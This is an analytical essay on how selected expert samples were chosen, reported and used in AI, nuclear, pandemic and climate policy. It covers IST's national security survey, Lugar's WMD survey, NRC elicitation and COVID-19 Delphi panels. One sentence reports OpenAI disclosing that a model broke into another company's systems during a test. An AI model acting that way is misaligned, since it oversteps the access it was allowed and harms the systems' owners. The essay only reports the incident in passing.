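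Cybersecurity Dive, another trade publication, gave the number of respondents and the dates of the survey and called the report a "high-quality snapshot" of the fears and expectations behind AI policy debates. It didn't mention that IST recruited through its networks or considered the sample unrepresentative. It also presented results from the cybersecurity section, such as the 57 percent who thought AI was helping attackers more than defenders, as if they came from all 111 respondents.

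The same mistake appeared in a headline in Russia. *85% экспертов по нацбезопасности требуют надзора за ИИ до развёртывания моделей* ("85% of national security experts demand oversight of AI before models are deployed"; Darth Sahara, 2026) introduced the survey of 111 practitioners and then gave the 85 percent as their view. The figure came from the cybersecurity section, so it represents about 36 people, but readers would reasonably take it to mean about 94. The headline also changed the timing. Those respondents wanted oversight before AI systems reach certain capabilities, which may be well before or after a company deploys a particular model.

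IST made this error easy. The press release gives the number of people who answered each specialist section, but the web page lists the same percentages without those numbers. A journalist working from the web page would have had to open the full report to learn that the 85 percent came from 42 people.

### The case for surveying this group anyway

The best argument for IST's approach is that it may be the only way to survey national security professionals. Mauro quotes Bridget Williams, a co-author from the Forecasting Research Institute, as saying that her institute had found this group very difficult to reach and that the sample included many people currently serving in government. IST's project page, *AI Risk Barometer*, also says that little research exists on what national security professionals think about advanced AI.

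The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) stretches this argument when it promotes the survey. Its launch event page, *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), calls it "the first unclassified survey of national security practitioners". Five weeks earlier, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* had reported on a survey of foreign policy experts with more than three times as many respondents. Many of those experts may never have worked in national security, so IST's survey may still be the first of its exact kind. But the larger CFR survey makes Tkeshelashvili and colleagues less convincing when they say that the size of their sample sets it apart.

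Still, officials are hard to reach, and the survey does show that some experienced national security professionals worry about losing control of AI, so the concern isn't confined to AI companies and campaign groups. The 97 respondents don't need to be a representative sample to show that the view exists.

The more than 1,000 written answers may be more useful than the percentages. Respondents said the government lacks the staff to judge AI companies' claims, has no independent way to test the most capable models and keeps its military data in systems that can't exchange it. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. An auditor could check most of these complaints against staffing records, budgets and contracts, whether or not the people who made them were typical of the profession.

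IST closed the survey on 15 July 2026, six days before OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. Tkeshelashvili said in the press release that this and similar incidents would surely have influenced the answers. The respondents may therefore have held quite different views by that autumn, when IST discussed the results with people from industry, government and research (Verman and Karlen, 2026, *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security Survey*).

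## How selected expert samples were used in nuclear policy

In 2005, two decades before IST's survey, US Senator Richard Lugar published a survey of prominent security experts on the risk of attacks with nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons. Enough time has passed to see who quoted it and how its forecasts turned out. Nuclear regulators have consulted much smaller panels of experts about reactor accidents and earthquakes. They have written rules for choosing and questioning these experts, and they use the answers in safety decisions.

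### How Lugar chose the experts

Lugar chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and, with Senator Sam Nunn, had written the 1991 law under which the United States paid to secure and destroy Soviet weapons. For *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005), he sent questionnaires to 132 experts "whose opinions I value and respect" and received 85 back. He looked for people on the political right and left and wrote to several dozen abroad, but left out officials then serving in the administration. He did not mention drawing the names from a list or using any test of expertise.

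For *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024), Booker, Baxter and Scouras interviewed Dan Diller, who had worked on Lugar's survey. Diller described it as a "hearing" of experts whom Lugar and his staff knew. Lugar telephoned some of the people who hadn't replied, which probably helped raise the response rate to 64 percent, twice IST's.

The choice of these 132 people probably affected the answers on policy. The respondents included Nunn, and 27 of the 85 named the Nunn–Lugar programme or one of its aims as the world's top priority in this field. Seventy-nine percent said their country spent too little on stopping the spread of such weapons, and nobody said it spent too much. These answers are weak evidence of what the wider profession thought, because one of the programme's two founders picked the sample and the other was in it. Lugar warned that the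 study was not a scientific poll of the national security community.

The experts also estimated the chance of four kinds of attack within ten years:

| Attack | Answers | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 79 | 20% | 29.2% |
| Major biological attack | 79 | 20% | 32.6% |
| Major chemical attack | 80 | 15% | 30.5% |
| "Dirty bomb" that spreads radioactive material | 82 | 40% | 39.8% |

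Estimates of the chance of a nuclear explosion ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Four people were certain that an attack would happen, and without them the average would have been about 25 percent instead of 29. Another 13 gave a figure from 50 to 59 percent, while the ranges just below and above that had one answer each. Booker and colleagues suspect that many respondents wrote 50, which can mean "I don't know". If all 13 did, their answers and the four at 100 percent account for almost half of the average.

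Lugar also put the combined risk of any such attack as high as 50 percent over five years and 70 percent over ten, although the survey had no question about it. Booker and colleagues write that no combination of the averages or medians produces these figures. But combining the medians as if the four risks were independent gives 48 and 67 percent, so Lugar may have rounded up from there. If so, he used a calculation that he calls invalid in his own report, because the risks are not independent. If the attacks tended to happen together, the combined chance over ten years could be as low as 40 percent, the median for a dirty bomb alone.

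### How others quoted the survey

Diller told Booker and colleagues that the team had emphasised the percentages because they would get the most news attention. Lugar's press release, quoted in beSpacific's *Lugar Releases New Report on WMD Threats and Responses*, announced that, according to the survey, "the world faces a 29 percent chance of a nuclear attack". That figure alone does not show that the median was 20 percent or that the answers covered the whole scale. CBS News reported the 29.2 percent and wrongly added that none of the experts thought their country was spending enough, when 21 percent of them did.

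Booker and colleagues found 119 documents from 2005 to mid-2023 that cited the survey. Only 14 criticised it, and another 15 raised doubts but used its results anyway. Of the 94 that quoted specific results, 14 mentioned how widely the answers varied.

In an appendix, Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) reproduce what each document said, so the errors can be traced. A 2007 report from the Congressional Research Service gave a 40 percent chance of a dirty bomb attack "in the United States" by 2015, but the survey question hadn't named a country. The same year, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wrote that over half of respondents put the probability above 30 percent, apparently meaning a nuclear attack. That would be impossible, because the median was 20 percent. A handbook for parliamentarians from the Inter-Parliamentary Union misreported the median probability as a share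 of people, stating that "a median of 20 per cent agreed". IST's press release made the same mistake with its 33 percent figure.

In 2006 Matthew Bunn published a mathematical model of nuclear terrorism, with a worked example that gave a 29 percent risk over ten years. This matched Lugar's average and made it look more solid than it was, though Bunn noted that the match was due to chance. Ten years later, an article in the journal *Risk Analysis* used the two figures together to suggest that the risk was quite large.

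There is much less evidence that the survey changed a decision. Besides the Congressional Research Service report, Booker and colleagues found only three federal documents that cited it. Their count is a little low because it omits the Defense Science Board report that they quote elsewhere. Officials may also have read the survey without citing it, or cited it in papers that aren't public.

In one of the three documents, the record of a 2007 Senate hearing, a witness used the survey to support a decision that officials had already made. Scholars call this symbolic use. The witness cited the survey's finding on dirty bombs and said that "therefore" the government had taken important steps, such as setting up a central office for radiological threats in 2004. But Lugar published the survey in 2005, and the questionnaire had listed the office's creation among the previous year's encouraging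 developments.

### What ten years without an attack can show

No nuclear attack took place in the ten years after the survey. By December 2009, one respondent was mocking the group's "pessimistic findings" in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009).

The political scientist John Mueller thinks such forecasts belong to a long tradition of exaggeration. In a summary of *Atomic Obsession*, Mueller (2012) argued that nuclear weapons are out of reach for terrorists and have had quite a limited effect on history. Stigler (2011), reviewing the book, noted that it cites many alarming predictions of nuclear terrorism that turned out to be wrong. Stigler also wrote that bomb material is very hard to steal and that building a weapon from it would take experiments beyond the ability of terrorist groups.

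Other critics objected to the choice of forecasters. Baxter and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Huemer, who argued that the people most inclined to worry about national security threats are the most likely to become national security experts. The journalist Carl Bialik added that these experts' knowledge is more valuable when the risk is greater. If Huemer and Bialik are right, even a random sample of the profession would overstate the danger.

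The Belfer Center's *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* answered the skeptic John Mueller partly by quoting Robert Gates, then defence secretary, who said that the thought of a terrorist with a nuclear weapon kept every senior leader awake at night. The quotation is good evidence of what leaders feared, but it doesn't show that the fear was justified.

A better defence is that the forecasts were less extreme than they sounded. The median expert put the chance of an attack at 20 percent, which made a decade without one four times as likely. Governments also tried to prevent an attack and may have succeeded. The case for prevention doesn't depend on a high probability either. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, put the risk of nuclear terrorism within a decade below 1 percent and still considered it unacceptable.

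Ten years without an attack are only weak evidence about which forecast was right. A forecast of 20 percent implied an 80 percent chance of no attack, and a forecast of 1 percent implied a 99 percent chance. Someone who thought the two equally credible in 2005 should have favoured the lower one after the decade passed, but only by 55 to 45. The decade did show that the four people who were certain of an attack were wrong.

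Booker and colleagues overlook this when they call the experts' predictions poor because no attack occurred. In their own illustration, combining the survey answers with the absence of attacks lowered the average ten-year estimate only from 29.2 to 23.2 percent.

The survey also asked how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons within ten years, which made its predictions easier to test than those of most surveys. The median answer was four, and 69 of the 77 people who answered said at least two. North Korea, which first tested a weapon in 2006, is the only country that might count. About nine in ten of these experts therefore guessed too high. Because they gave a number of countries rather than a probability, their error is harder to attribute to chance.

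### How regulators choose and question experts on reactor safety

Serious reactor accidents are also too rare for analysts to estimate their frequency by counting them. Analysts estimate the chance of each failure that could lead to one and combine the results. They ask experts about questions that experiments can't settle, such as whether a containment building would withstand a particular explosion.

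The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used expert judgments in NUREG-1150, a study of five American nuclear plants. Critics of the first draft, published in 1987, objected to how the study team had collected those judgments. The team then set up broader panels with a more formal procedure and published the final version in 1990.

The team first picked the uncertain questions that mattered most to the overall risk. It chose experts for their publications and experience, and drew them from a mix of national laboratories, universities, consultancies and industry. It trained them to express uncertainty as probabilities and warned them about common errors such as overconfidence. The experts received the available evidence, prepared their own analyses, and met to present them and question one another. After these discussions, a specialist in elicitation interviewed each expert separately.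 The experts checked the written record of what they had said, and the team gave each expert's answers equal weight.

*Eliciting and Analyzing Expert Judgment*, a handbook Meyer and Booker wrote for the NRC, sets out methods of this kind. Jane Booker later co-wrote the critique of Lugar's survey, so she was judging the survey against a method she had helped to develop. In the critique, Booker and colleagues define an expert as someone whom peers recognise as knowledgeable, and consider people who nominate themselves less desirable. They recommend starting with an "advisor expert", a friendly insider who identifies other experts, helps word the questions and tries them out first.

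This is very close to referral sampling from a single seed and carries the same risk of bias. Booker and colleagues suggest that organisers may need several advisers, but mainly to cover different subjects. Organisers would also need advisers who disagree with one another.

The best-known rules for handling disagreement among experts came from the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee in 1997. In the 1980s, two large studies, one for the NRC and one for the electricity industry, had estimated quite different earthquake hazards at the same sites in the eastern United States. The average in the NRC's study depended heavily on one expert's model of how strongly the ground would shake, much as four respondents raised the average in Lugar's survey. The committee concluded that the main pitfalls in such studies were procedural, not technical.

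Its guidelines describe four levels of study. In the simplest, one analyst reviews the published evidence and sets out the range of defensible interpretations. In the most demanding, a facilitator leads a panel. The organisers seek nominations, as some climate researchers do, and select people who know the subject, have enough time and will judge rival theories impartially. A scientist who has published a model can defend it before the panel as a "proponent". The panel members are "evaluators" and must weigh every serious model, including any of their own.

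The experts study a common set of data and meet in workshops, where evaluators question the proponents. The facilitator shows the evaluators how their judgments affect the final hazard estimate, and the evaluators can then revise those judgments. A separate group of peer reviewers follows the study from the start and can object to the science or the procedure.

The goal is to capture the range of views that the informed technical community would hold if all its members had done the same work. A random poll of seismologists couldn't measure this, because most have never studied the evidence about the site.

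Regulators use the results as numerical estimates. The NRC used NUREG-1150 to help decide which safety problems and research to prioritize. For earthquakes, analysts turn the panel's judgments into a curve showing how often shaking at a site is likely to exceed any given level. NRC rules in force since 1997 require applicants for new plants to account for uncertainty in the earthquake hazard. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the NRC told owners of existing plants to recalculate the hazard at their sites. Owners in the central and eastern states used a shared model of earthquake sources that specialists had built under the committee's guidelines, and the owners of three western plants ran their own studies under the same guidelines. If the new hazard exceeded what a plant's designers had assumed, its owner had to do further analysis.

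The procedure can show, before anyone uses the estimate, that an expert misunderstood a question or that one person's model largely determines the result. It doesn't prove that the judgments were accurate, and an estimate of one severe accident in many thousands of years is even harder to check than Lugar's 20 percent.

### Specialists and skilled forecasters in 2024

The Forecasting Research Institute and Open Nuclear Network, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear risk, took a more structured approach to the kind of question Lugar had asked. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) used interviews and surveys to collect forecasts from 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters. Respondents were asked for the probability that a nuclear catastrophe, defined as nuclear weapons killing at least 10 million people, would occur by 2045.

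The median specialist said 5 percent and the median superforecaster 1 percent. Both figures are compatible with Lugar's 20 percent, because a single bomb that killed far fewer than 10 million people could have met Lugar's definition. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) stresses how much severity can vary, from one small weapon on a battlefield to the destruction of several big cities.

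The specialists may have given the higher figure because they know more about how a crisis could escalate. They may also have entered the field because they were already worried, as Huemer would expect, or the most worried specialists may have been the most willing to take part. But specialists aren't always the more alarmed group, as LEAP's forecasts of an AI-driven disaster showed.

Waiting until 2045 won't do much to show which group forecast better. If no catastrophe happens by then, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a 99 percent chance and the specialists 95 percent, so their forecasts will have been almost equally accurate.

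Superforecasters earn their reputation on questions that resolve often enough to be scored, and skill at those may not carry over to nuclear war. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes eight forecasters with excellent records who, in March 2022, estimated the chance of dying in the following month from a Russian nuclear weapon detonated over London. The highest estimate was about four million times the lowest. These two estimates could not both have been close to the truth, and the forecasters' records gave no way to tell which of the eight to trust.

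Open Nuclear Network's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024) promoted the study as having asked more nuclear policy experts to forecast nuclear catastrophes than any earlier study, though a large sample doesn't remove bias in who took part.

### A sponsor's standing and a documented procedure

People trusted Lugar's survey largely because they trusted Lugar. When Professor John Baylis recommended it to the UK Parliament's defence committee in 2006, he said the senator had "a respected reputation" on the subject. Baxter and colleagues quote two unsuccessful requests for the anonymous answers, one to Lugar's office and one to the Lugar Center. By contrast, readers of a seismic hazard study can follow the evaluators' reasoning and see what the peer reviewers thought of it.

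Procedure probably explains only part of the difference in influence. The NRC consulted its panels because it had to make decisions that required a number. No agency had a rule for what to do if the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world was 29 percent instead of 10, so even a flawless survey might have had little effect.

Unlike earthquakes, terrorists can also respond to precautions, and may choose another target when guards protect the first. At a congressional hearing in 2005, one witness said the consensus of Lugar's experts was a 50 percent chance of an attack within ten years, and called that too optimistic. Another, Raymond Juzaitis of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, refused to give a figure because there were "too many human factors involved". A formal procedure can make experts explain their assumptions about those factors, but it can't give them knowledge they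 don't have.

In *Framing the Questions*, Scouras considers whether studying nuclear risk could usefully inform policy even if it never gives a precise probability. Lugar's team hoped the second half of the survey, which asked what governments should do, would be useful in a similar way. Diller thought those answers described the experts' beliefs more accurately than the percentages did. But they received less than a tenth of the citations to individual questions, partly because the team had put the percentages first.

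The 2024 study was more carefully designed than Lugar's survey, but no regulator was waiting for its results. Its organisers arranged to present them at an event alongside a UN disarmament committee meeting, where diplomats could hear the estimates but did not have to use them.

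## How selected expert samples were used in pandemic policy

In 2015, researchers surveyed experts about the danger of biological weapons. One later survey covered what governments should do to end COVID-19, and another covered where the virus had come from. Both COVID-19 surveys set off public arguments, partly about whether the right people had answered.

### Judging the bioweapons threat

When Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) published *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, the US government had stopped funding gain-of-function studies on influenza, experiments that can give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily. The government wanted a risk–benefit analysis before deciding what to do next, covering laboratory accidents, the chance that the research could produce a weapon, and the chance that publishing it would help others make one. Boddie and colleagues argued that analysts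 first needed to know how likely bioweapons were to threaten the country and how much legitimate research was at risk of misuse. They called this kind of assessment "fraught with uncertainty".

Disagreement about the likelihood of an attack can change the government's decision about whether to fund research. Suppose a bioweapon attack would kill 100,000 people, and published research would be responsible for one attack in fifty. An expert who puts the chance of an attack at 5 percent would expect the research to cause 100 deaths, while one who puts it at 50 percent would expect 1,000. If the research would also save 500 lives by improving vaccines, funding it would save lives on balance under the first estimate but not under the second. Officials would learn more from seeing both estimates than from the average, and Morgan recommended showing answers separately whenever experts hold incompatible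 views.

Boddie and colleagues ran a Delphi study. A companion paper, *Expert Views on Biological Threat Characterization for the U.S. Government*, used it to ask US experts in biosecurity and biodefence which safeguards should apply to defensive research on dangerous pathogens. These experts know the subject well, but people who choose a career in biodefence probably take the threat more seriously than most scientists do. Influenza researchers who had lost their funding would have had a reason to play down the threat. A panel meant to inform the funding decision would need to include both groups.

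### How a core group built the COVID-19 panel

In the journal *Nature*, Lazarus, Romero and colleagues (2022) reported *A multinational Delphi consensus to end the COVID-19 public health threat*, for which they sought agreement on policy among 386 panellists from 112 countries and territories. Four co-chairs first chose a core group of 40 people, mainly for their publications and public engagement on COVID-19. The chairs knew 29 of them well, and another seven came through referrals. The remaining four were presumably the chairs themselves.

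Core members then suggested experts from their own professional networks. Many of the first people they suggested had already worked with the chairs. The core group also searched a medical database for people who had published COVID-19 research in countries with too few candidates. This brought in some people from outside its networks.

Lazarus and colleagues invited 696 people, of whom 386 (55 percent) joined the panel. They also give a response rate of 82 percent, which leaves out everyone who never opened the first questionnaire. They reason that the invitation told people to take part if they considered their expertise relevant, so many who didn't join may have thought they weren't qualified. But others may have been too busy or disliked the idea of a consensus statement.

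The panel judged 41 statements about the pandemic and 57 recommendations. Every item reached consensus, defined as at least 67 percent of those who answered agreeing or somewhat agreeing. Average agreement with the statements was 89 percent in the first round, 90 percent in the second and 96 percent in the third. For the recommendations, it rose from 93 to 98 percent over two rounds.

Dropout probably explains little of this rise. Agreement with the statements rose mostly between the second and third rounds, when the share of panellists answering fell only from 85 to 82 percent. Lazarus and colleagues had also rewritten statements in response to thousands of comments. These edits may have corrected errors or removed whatever people objected to, and either would raise agreement without changing anyone's mind.

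The definition of consensus also includes people who agreed with reservations. For example, 88 percent are counted as agreeing that blaming unvaccinated people for the continuing pandemic shifted attention away from government accountability, but only 57 percent agreed outright. The most disputed recommendation was to consider economic incentives for vaccination, which 18 percent opposed.

By the time of publication, 184 organisations in 72 countries had endorsed the panel's results. Endorsing a list of recommendations takes an organisation very little effort, so the endorsements are weak evidence that any government changed its policy. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Reactions to expert panel recommendations to end covid-19 threat* (2022), the public health academic Rafael Cofiño called the study interesting.

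Later policies that match the recommendations wouldn't be enough to show influence either. For example, the panel wanted governments to remove economic barriers to testing, but Lazarus and colleagues note that some countries already offered free tests. Showing that the study influenced a decision would require a document or an official linking the two.

*Prioritizing Global Public Health Investments for COVID-19 Response in Real Time* (Osewe and Peters, 2022) reports a smaller Delphi study, in which 27 health security experts rated possible uses of pandemic funding early in the crisis. This study had a more obvious user, since Osewe was head of the health sector group at the Asian Development Bank and Peters was a consultant there. A lender deciding which health projects to fund can use such a ranking directly, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used its experts' estimates. However,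 the experts came partly from governments and international agencies, so the ranking may partly reflect what those bodies already planned to fund.

### How panel selection can create consensus

A core group can recruit a panel that looks united from a field that is divided. In a hypothetical field, half the experts support a policy and half oppose it. When asked to name colleagues, supporters name other supporters 80 percent of the time, and opponents name supporters 20 percent of the time. The chairs all support the policy, and supporters are twice as likely as opponents to accept an invitation to the final panel.

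| Stage | Share who support the policy |
|---|---|
| Whole field | 50% |
| Core group named by the chairs | 80% |
| People named by the core group | 68% |
| People who accept the invitation | 81% |

This panel would easily pass a 67 percent threshold, even though nobody lied or tried to exclude opponents. Recruiting more panellists the same way would not help.

Kepp, Aavitsland and colleagues (2024) argue in *Panel stacking is a threat to consensus statement validity* that something similar happened in the COVID-19 study. They looked for panellists named in campaigns they classed as "Zero-COVID", meaning efforts to eliminate the virus instead of limiting its spread. They found 73 among the 367 panellists who allowed their names to be published (20 percent), including 14 of the 40 core members. They estimate that key members of such groups made up less than 1 percent of scientists who wrote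 about COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. Only two of the 73 had declared their advocacy as a competing interest.

The clearest example is "vaccines-plus", a policy of combining vaccination with other prevention measures, treatment and financial support. Forty-one panellists had signed a public letter advocating it before the panel ranked 57 recommendations. The recommendation that every country adopt a vaccines-plus approach came third. Without knowing about the letter, a reader could mistake the ranking for the view of neutral experts.

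Yet the advocates' own votes can't explain why agreement with the final recommendations averaged 98 percent. Even if all 73 known advocates agreed with every recommendation, average agreement among the other panellists must have been about 97 percent. If the core group had a large effect on the result, it must have been through its choice of other panellists, its questions or their wording.

Kepp and colleagues make a good case that the choice of questions mattered. The statements and recommendations never mention lockdowns, learning loss, poverty or cost-benefit analysis. The panel also had no top-cited specialists from economics, psychology or the social sciences, who might have raised these subjects. Some items would have been hard for anyone to oppose, such as the recommendation to drop prevention measures that are no longer scientifically valid. A panel can agree almost completely on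 such items while disagreeing about how long schools should close.

Their count of advocates is less convincing as a measure of bias, because it doesn't show whether the panel also included people who had campaigned against restrictions. The comparison with all COVID-19 authors is also somewhat unfair, because the chairs deliberately chose people who were active in public debate. But Kepp and colleagues checked only a few well-known groups, so they may have missed some advocates.

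The critics weren't a neutral sample either. One ran a charity that studies the effects of COVID-19 policies, and another had written articles questioning the consensus on disease control. Both declared this. The blog Respectful Insolence accused Kepp and John Ioannidis, the paper's senior author, of treating the consensus as proof that scientists were biased against Ioannidis's opposition to lockdowns. The critics' motives don't affect the count of 73, which anyone can check against published lists of members and signatories.

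Lazarus and colleagues tried to limit network bias. Besides the database searches, they sought a balance of countries, genders and disciplines, let panellists say they weren't qualified to judge an item, and collected comments in writing so that dominant speakers couldn't silence others. They also reported where panellists disagreed. These steps made the panel more varied in background, but none ensured a mix of opinions on pandemic policy.

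The people found through the database could have provided a test, because many of them had no link to the core group. Lazarus and colleagues compared answers by country income, employment sector and field, but not by how panellists had joined. On seven items with relatively weak agreement, panellists who disagreed were more likely to work in low- and middle-income countries. If the database searches mostly added people from such countries, this may be weak evidence that people without links to the core group were less convinced, though local conditions could also explain the disagreement.

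*ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, a reporting guideline, tells organisers of consensus studies to discuss how representative their panel was and whether feedback between rounds could have biased the answers. Kepp and colleagues go further and want organisers to avoid filling panels with advocates. That could exclude some of the best-informed people, since experts on a crisis often end up advising or campaigning. The MIT-led Delphi study of AI risks faces the same difficulty. A practical alternative would be to recruit known opponents through separate chairs and publish each group's answers.

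### The survey on the origin of COVID-19

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, chose its experts differently for *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2024). The idea for the study came from John Halstead, a philosopher making a documentary about the pandemic's origin. Medical Brief reported that he had heard many claims about what most experts thought but found "no hard data to back it up".

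The team divided its sample among six world regions according to how much research each publishes in epidemiology and virology. It invited 1,138 experts and got usable answers from 168 (15 percent) in 47 countries. The respondents included 78 epidemiologists and 74 virologists. The survey was anonymous, and the team left out countries that the monitoring group Freedom House rates "not free", because experts there might face pressure or retaliation. This excluded China, where the first known outbreak occurred, so the results don't reflect the views of Chinese scientists.

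On average, the experts put the probability of a natural origin, meaning that the virus passed from animals to people, at 77 percent and that of a research-related accident at 21 percent. The median for a natural origin was 90 percent.

The experts' answers varied widely around the averages. A quarter of the experts put the chance of a natural origin above 95 percent, while 23 of the 168 put it below 50 percent and nine chose exactly 50. Some of those nine may have meant "I don't know", as Booker and colleagues suspected of the nuclear experts who answered 50 percent. Half of all respondents thought major gaps remained in research on the origin, and only 12 percent wanted no further research.

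Because 85 percent of those invited did not respond, non-response could have affected these figures. About 81 percent of respondents considered a natural origin more likely than not. If experts with that view were twice as likely to respond as the others, they would make up about 68 percent of those invited. They would have to be more than four times as likely to respond for their share to fall below half. The survey is therefore fairly strong evidence that most experts of the kind it invited favoured a natural origin, but much weaker evidence of how large the majority was.

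Another possible objection is that virologists have a stake in the answer, because governments might restrict their research if an accident caused the pandemic. The survey supports this concern, because 74 percent of respondents said that proof of an accident would change their views on how to prevent the first human infection, mostly in favour of stricter rules. Virologists gave a natural origin an average probability of 82 percent, compared with 72 percent among epidemiologists. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the epidemiologists alone still favoured a natural origin.

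The survey provoked an argument on social media. Medical Brief reported that some people praised it as "an important global survey" and others dismissed it as a "fake study". The most specific criticism was about what the respondents knew. A critical online summary of Enserink's *Virologists and epidemiologists back natural origin for COVID-19, survey suggests* (2024), an article in *Science*, pointed out that 78 percent of respondents weren't familiar with DEFUSE, a 2018 grant proposal for research on bat coronaviruses. Many people who suspect that the pandemic began with an accident consider the proposal important evidence. A third of respondents also claimed to know a paper that didn't exist.

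These findings show that many respondents weren't specialists on the origin question, so the average is better evidence of opinion in the two fields than of where the virus came from. An epidemiologist can still have sound reasons for favouring a natural origin without having read a particular grant proposal. Ackerman and colleagues found no significant difference between experts who said they knew the literature well and those who didn't. The invented paper makes this result less reassuring, because the comparison depends on respondents' own reports of what they had read.

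Halstead also commissioned a survey of superforecasters, who didn't need a career in virology to be selected. In Good Judgment's *Superforecasting COVID Origins* (2024), the forecasters gave a 1 percent chance to causes such as deliberate release.

The dispute over the pandemic's origin continued in 2024. In June, Ebright (2024) told a US Senate committee that the pandemic had begun in the same city as laboratories doing high-risk research on related viruses. Three months later, a group of scientists wrote in *The harms of promoting the lab leak hypothesis for SARS-CoV-2 origins* (2024) that most of the scientific evidence pointed to a natural origin, and that the laboratory theory dominated media attention without strong evidence.

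The COVID-19 surveys suggest that sample choice matters much less on uncontested questions. Lazarus and colleagues' panel agreed unanimously that countries should use standard definitions of a COVID-19 case, and a panel picked by Kepp would probably have agreed too. On a contested policy, the side that appears to have the majority can depend on whom the core group knows. A list-based sample like the one in the origin survey reduces that problem, but people who dislike the result can still argue that the list contains the wrong experts.

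### Forecasting AI and biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, dealt with a less polarised question, and some of its answers were soon tested against real events. In the study, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how this risk would change if large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, gained certain abilities.

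The experts came from leading molecular biology laboratories, a consortium of engineering biologists, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. People at such workshops are probably more worried about AI than the average biologist. But the superforecasters gave answers similar to the experts', so how the institute recruited its experts probably doesn't explain the main result.

The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent a year. This rose to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. They put the risk at 1.25 percent if AI allowed half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies kept their most advanced models closed and protected them against misuse, and the law also required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

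Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them by April 2025. By the experts' figures, the risk for 2028 was therefore about five times their starting estimate.

A later study found an error in the opposite direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results of a randomised trial run by the research group Active Site, which measured how much access to AI helped people with practical laboratory work. Most forecasters overestimated the help, and the superforecasters were more accurate than either group of specialists. Specialists can apparently underestimate how quickly AI will pass a written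 test and still overestimate how much it helps in the laboratory. The rise to 1.5 percent is therefore less certain, because it depended on a test result.

The forecasts have been useful to other researchers. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, drew on a forecasting survey that the institute helped to run, which may be the one that produced these forecasts. The forecasts are harder to link to government decisions. Biosecurity specialists had recommended DNA screening long before 2025, so a new screening law wouldn't show that officials had used the study.

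After seeing the trial results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their estimates also converged, as the COVID-19 panel's answers had. The forecasters had new experimental evidence, which is a better reason to converge than a rewritten statement. But they had also seen one another's forecasts, so some of the agreement may have come from people moving towards the group.

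## How selected expert samples were used in climate policy

Climate researchers have used selected experts to estimate things that nobody can measure yet, such as the cost of future warming or how much ice will melt by 2100. They have also used them to show how many scientists accept that people are causing the warming. One of the smallest samples, of 19 people, influenced a figure that the US government used to judge regulations.

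### Nordhaus's survey of climate damage

The economist William Nordhaus, who later shared a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, wanted to know how much global warming would cost. His paper *Expert opinion on climate change* (1994) reported in-depth interviews with social and natural scientists. *The Appallingly Bad Neoclassical Economics of Climate Change* (Keen, 2021) says Nordhaus wrote to 22 people, of whom 18 answered in full and one in part. The 19 respondents were ten economists, four other social scientists, and five natural scientists or engineers. *The Wisdom of the Economic Crowd* (Howard and Sylvan, 2016) calls them "handpicked" and says they all had a working knowledge of economic statistics.

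Nordhaus asked how much three warming scenarios would reduce gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. For a rise of 3°C by 2090, the average answer was a loss of 3.6 percent and the median was 1.9 percent. The eight economists who specialised in subjects other than the environment gave an average of 0.4 percent. The natural scientists' average was 12.3 percent, about 30 times as high.

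Because the gap was so wide, the overall average depended heavily on how many people Nordhaus invited from each field. Howard and Sylvan count three natural scientists among the 18 people who gave estimates, and those three account for more than half of the average. If Nordhaus had interviewed eight natural scientists and three of these economists, with the same group averages and the same answers from everyone else, the overall average would have been about 6.9 percent instead of 3.6 percent.

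One respondent, who had spent a career studying the atmosphere, refused to give any figures and wrote, "I marvel that economists are willing to make quantitative estimates". Morgan similarly cautions that an elicitation makes sense only if somebody has predictive expertise.

### How the answers reached a government estimate

The social cost of carbon is the estimated damage, in dollars, from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. US agencies used it to weigh the costs and benefits of regulations. A government working group, using three economic models, estimated it at $21 in 2010 and later raised the estimate to $37. One was Nordhaus's own model, DICE, which compares the cost of cutting emissions with the damage from warming.

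Howard and Sylvan report that the versions of DICE from 1999 to 2010 used the 1994 survey to set an allowance for catastrophic damage. The working group used the 2010 version for its 2013 update. Fewer than 20 people therefore influenced a dollar figure that agencies applied to rules. Their influence on that figure is hard to isolate, because DICE had many other inputs and the group averaged DICE's results with those of two other models.

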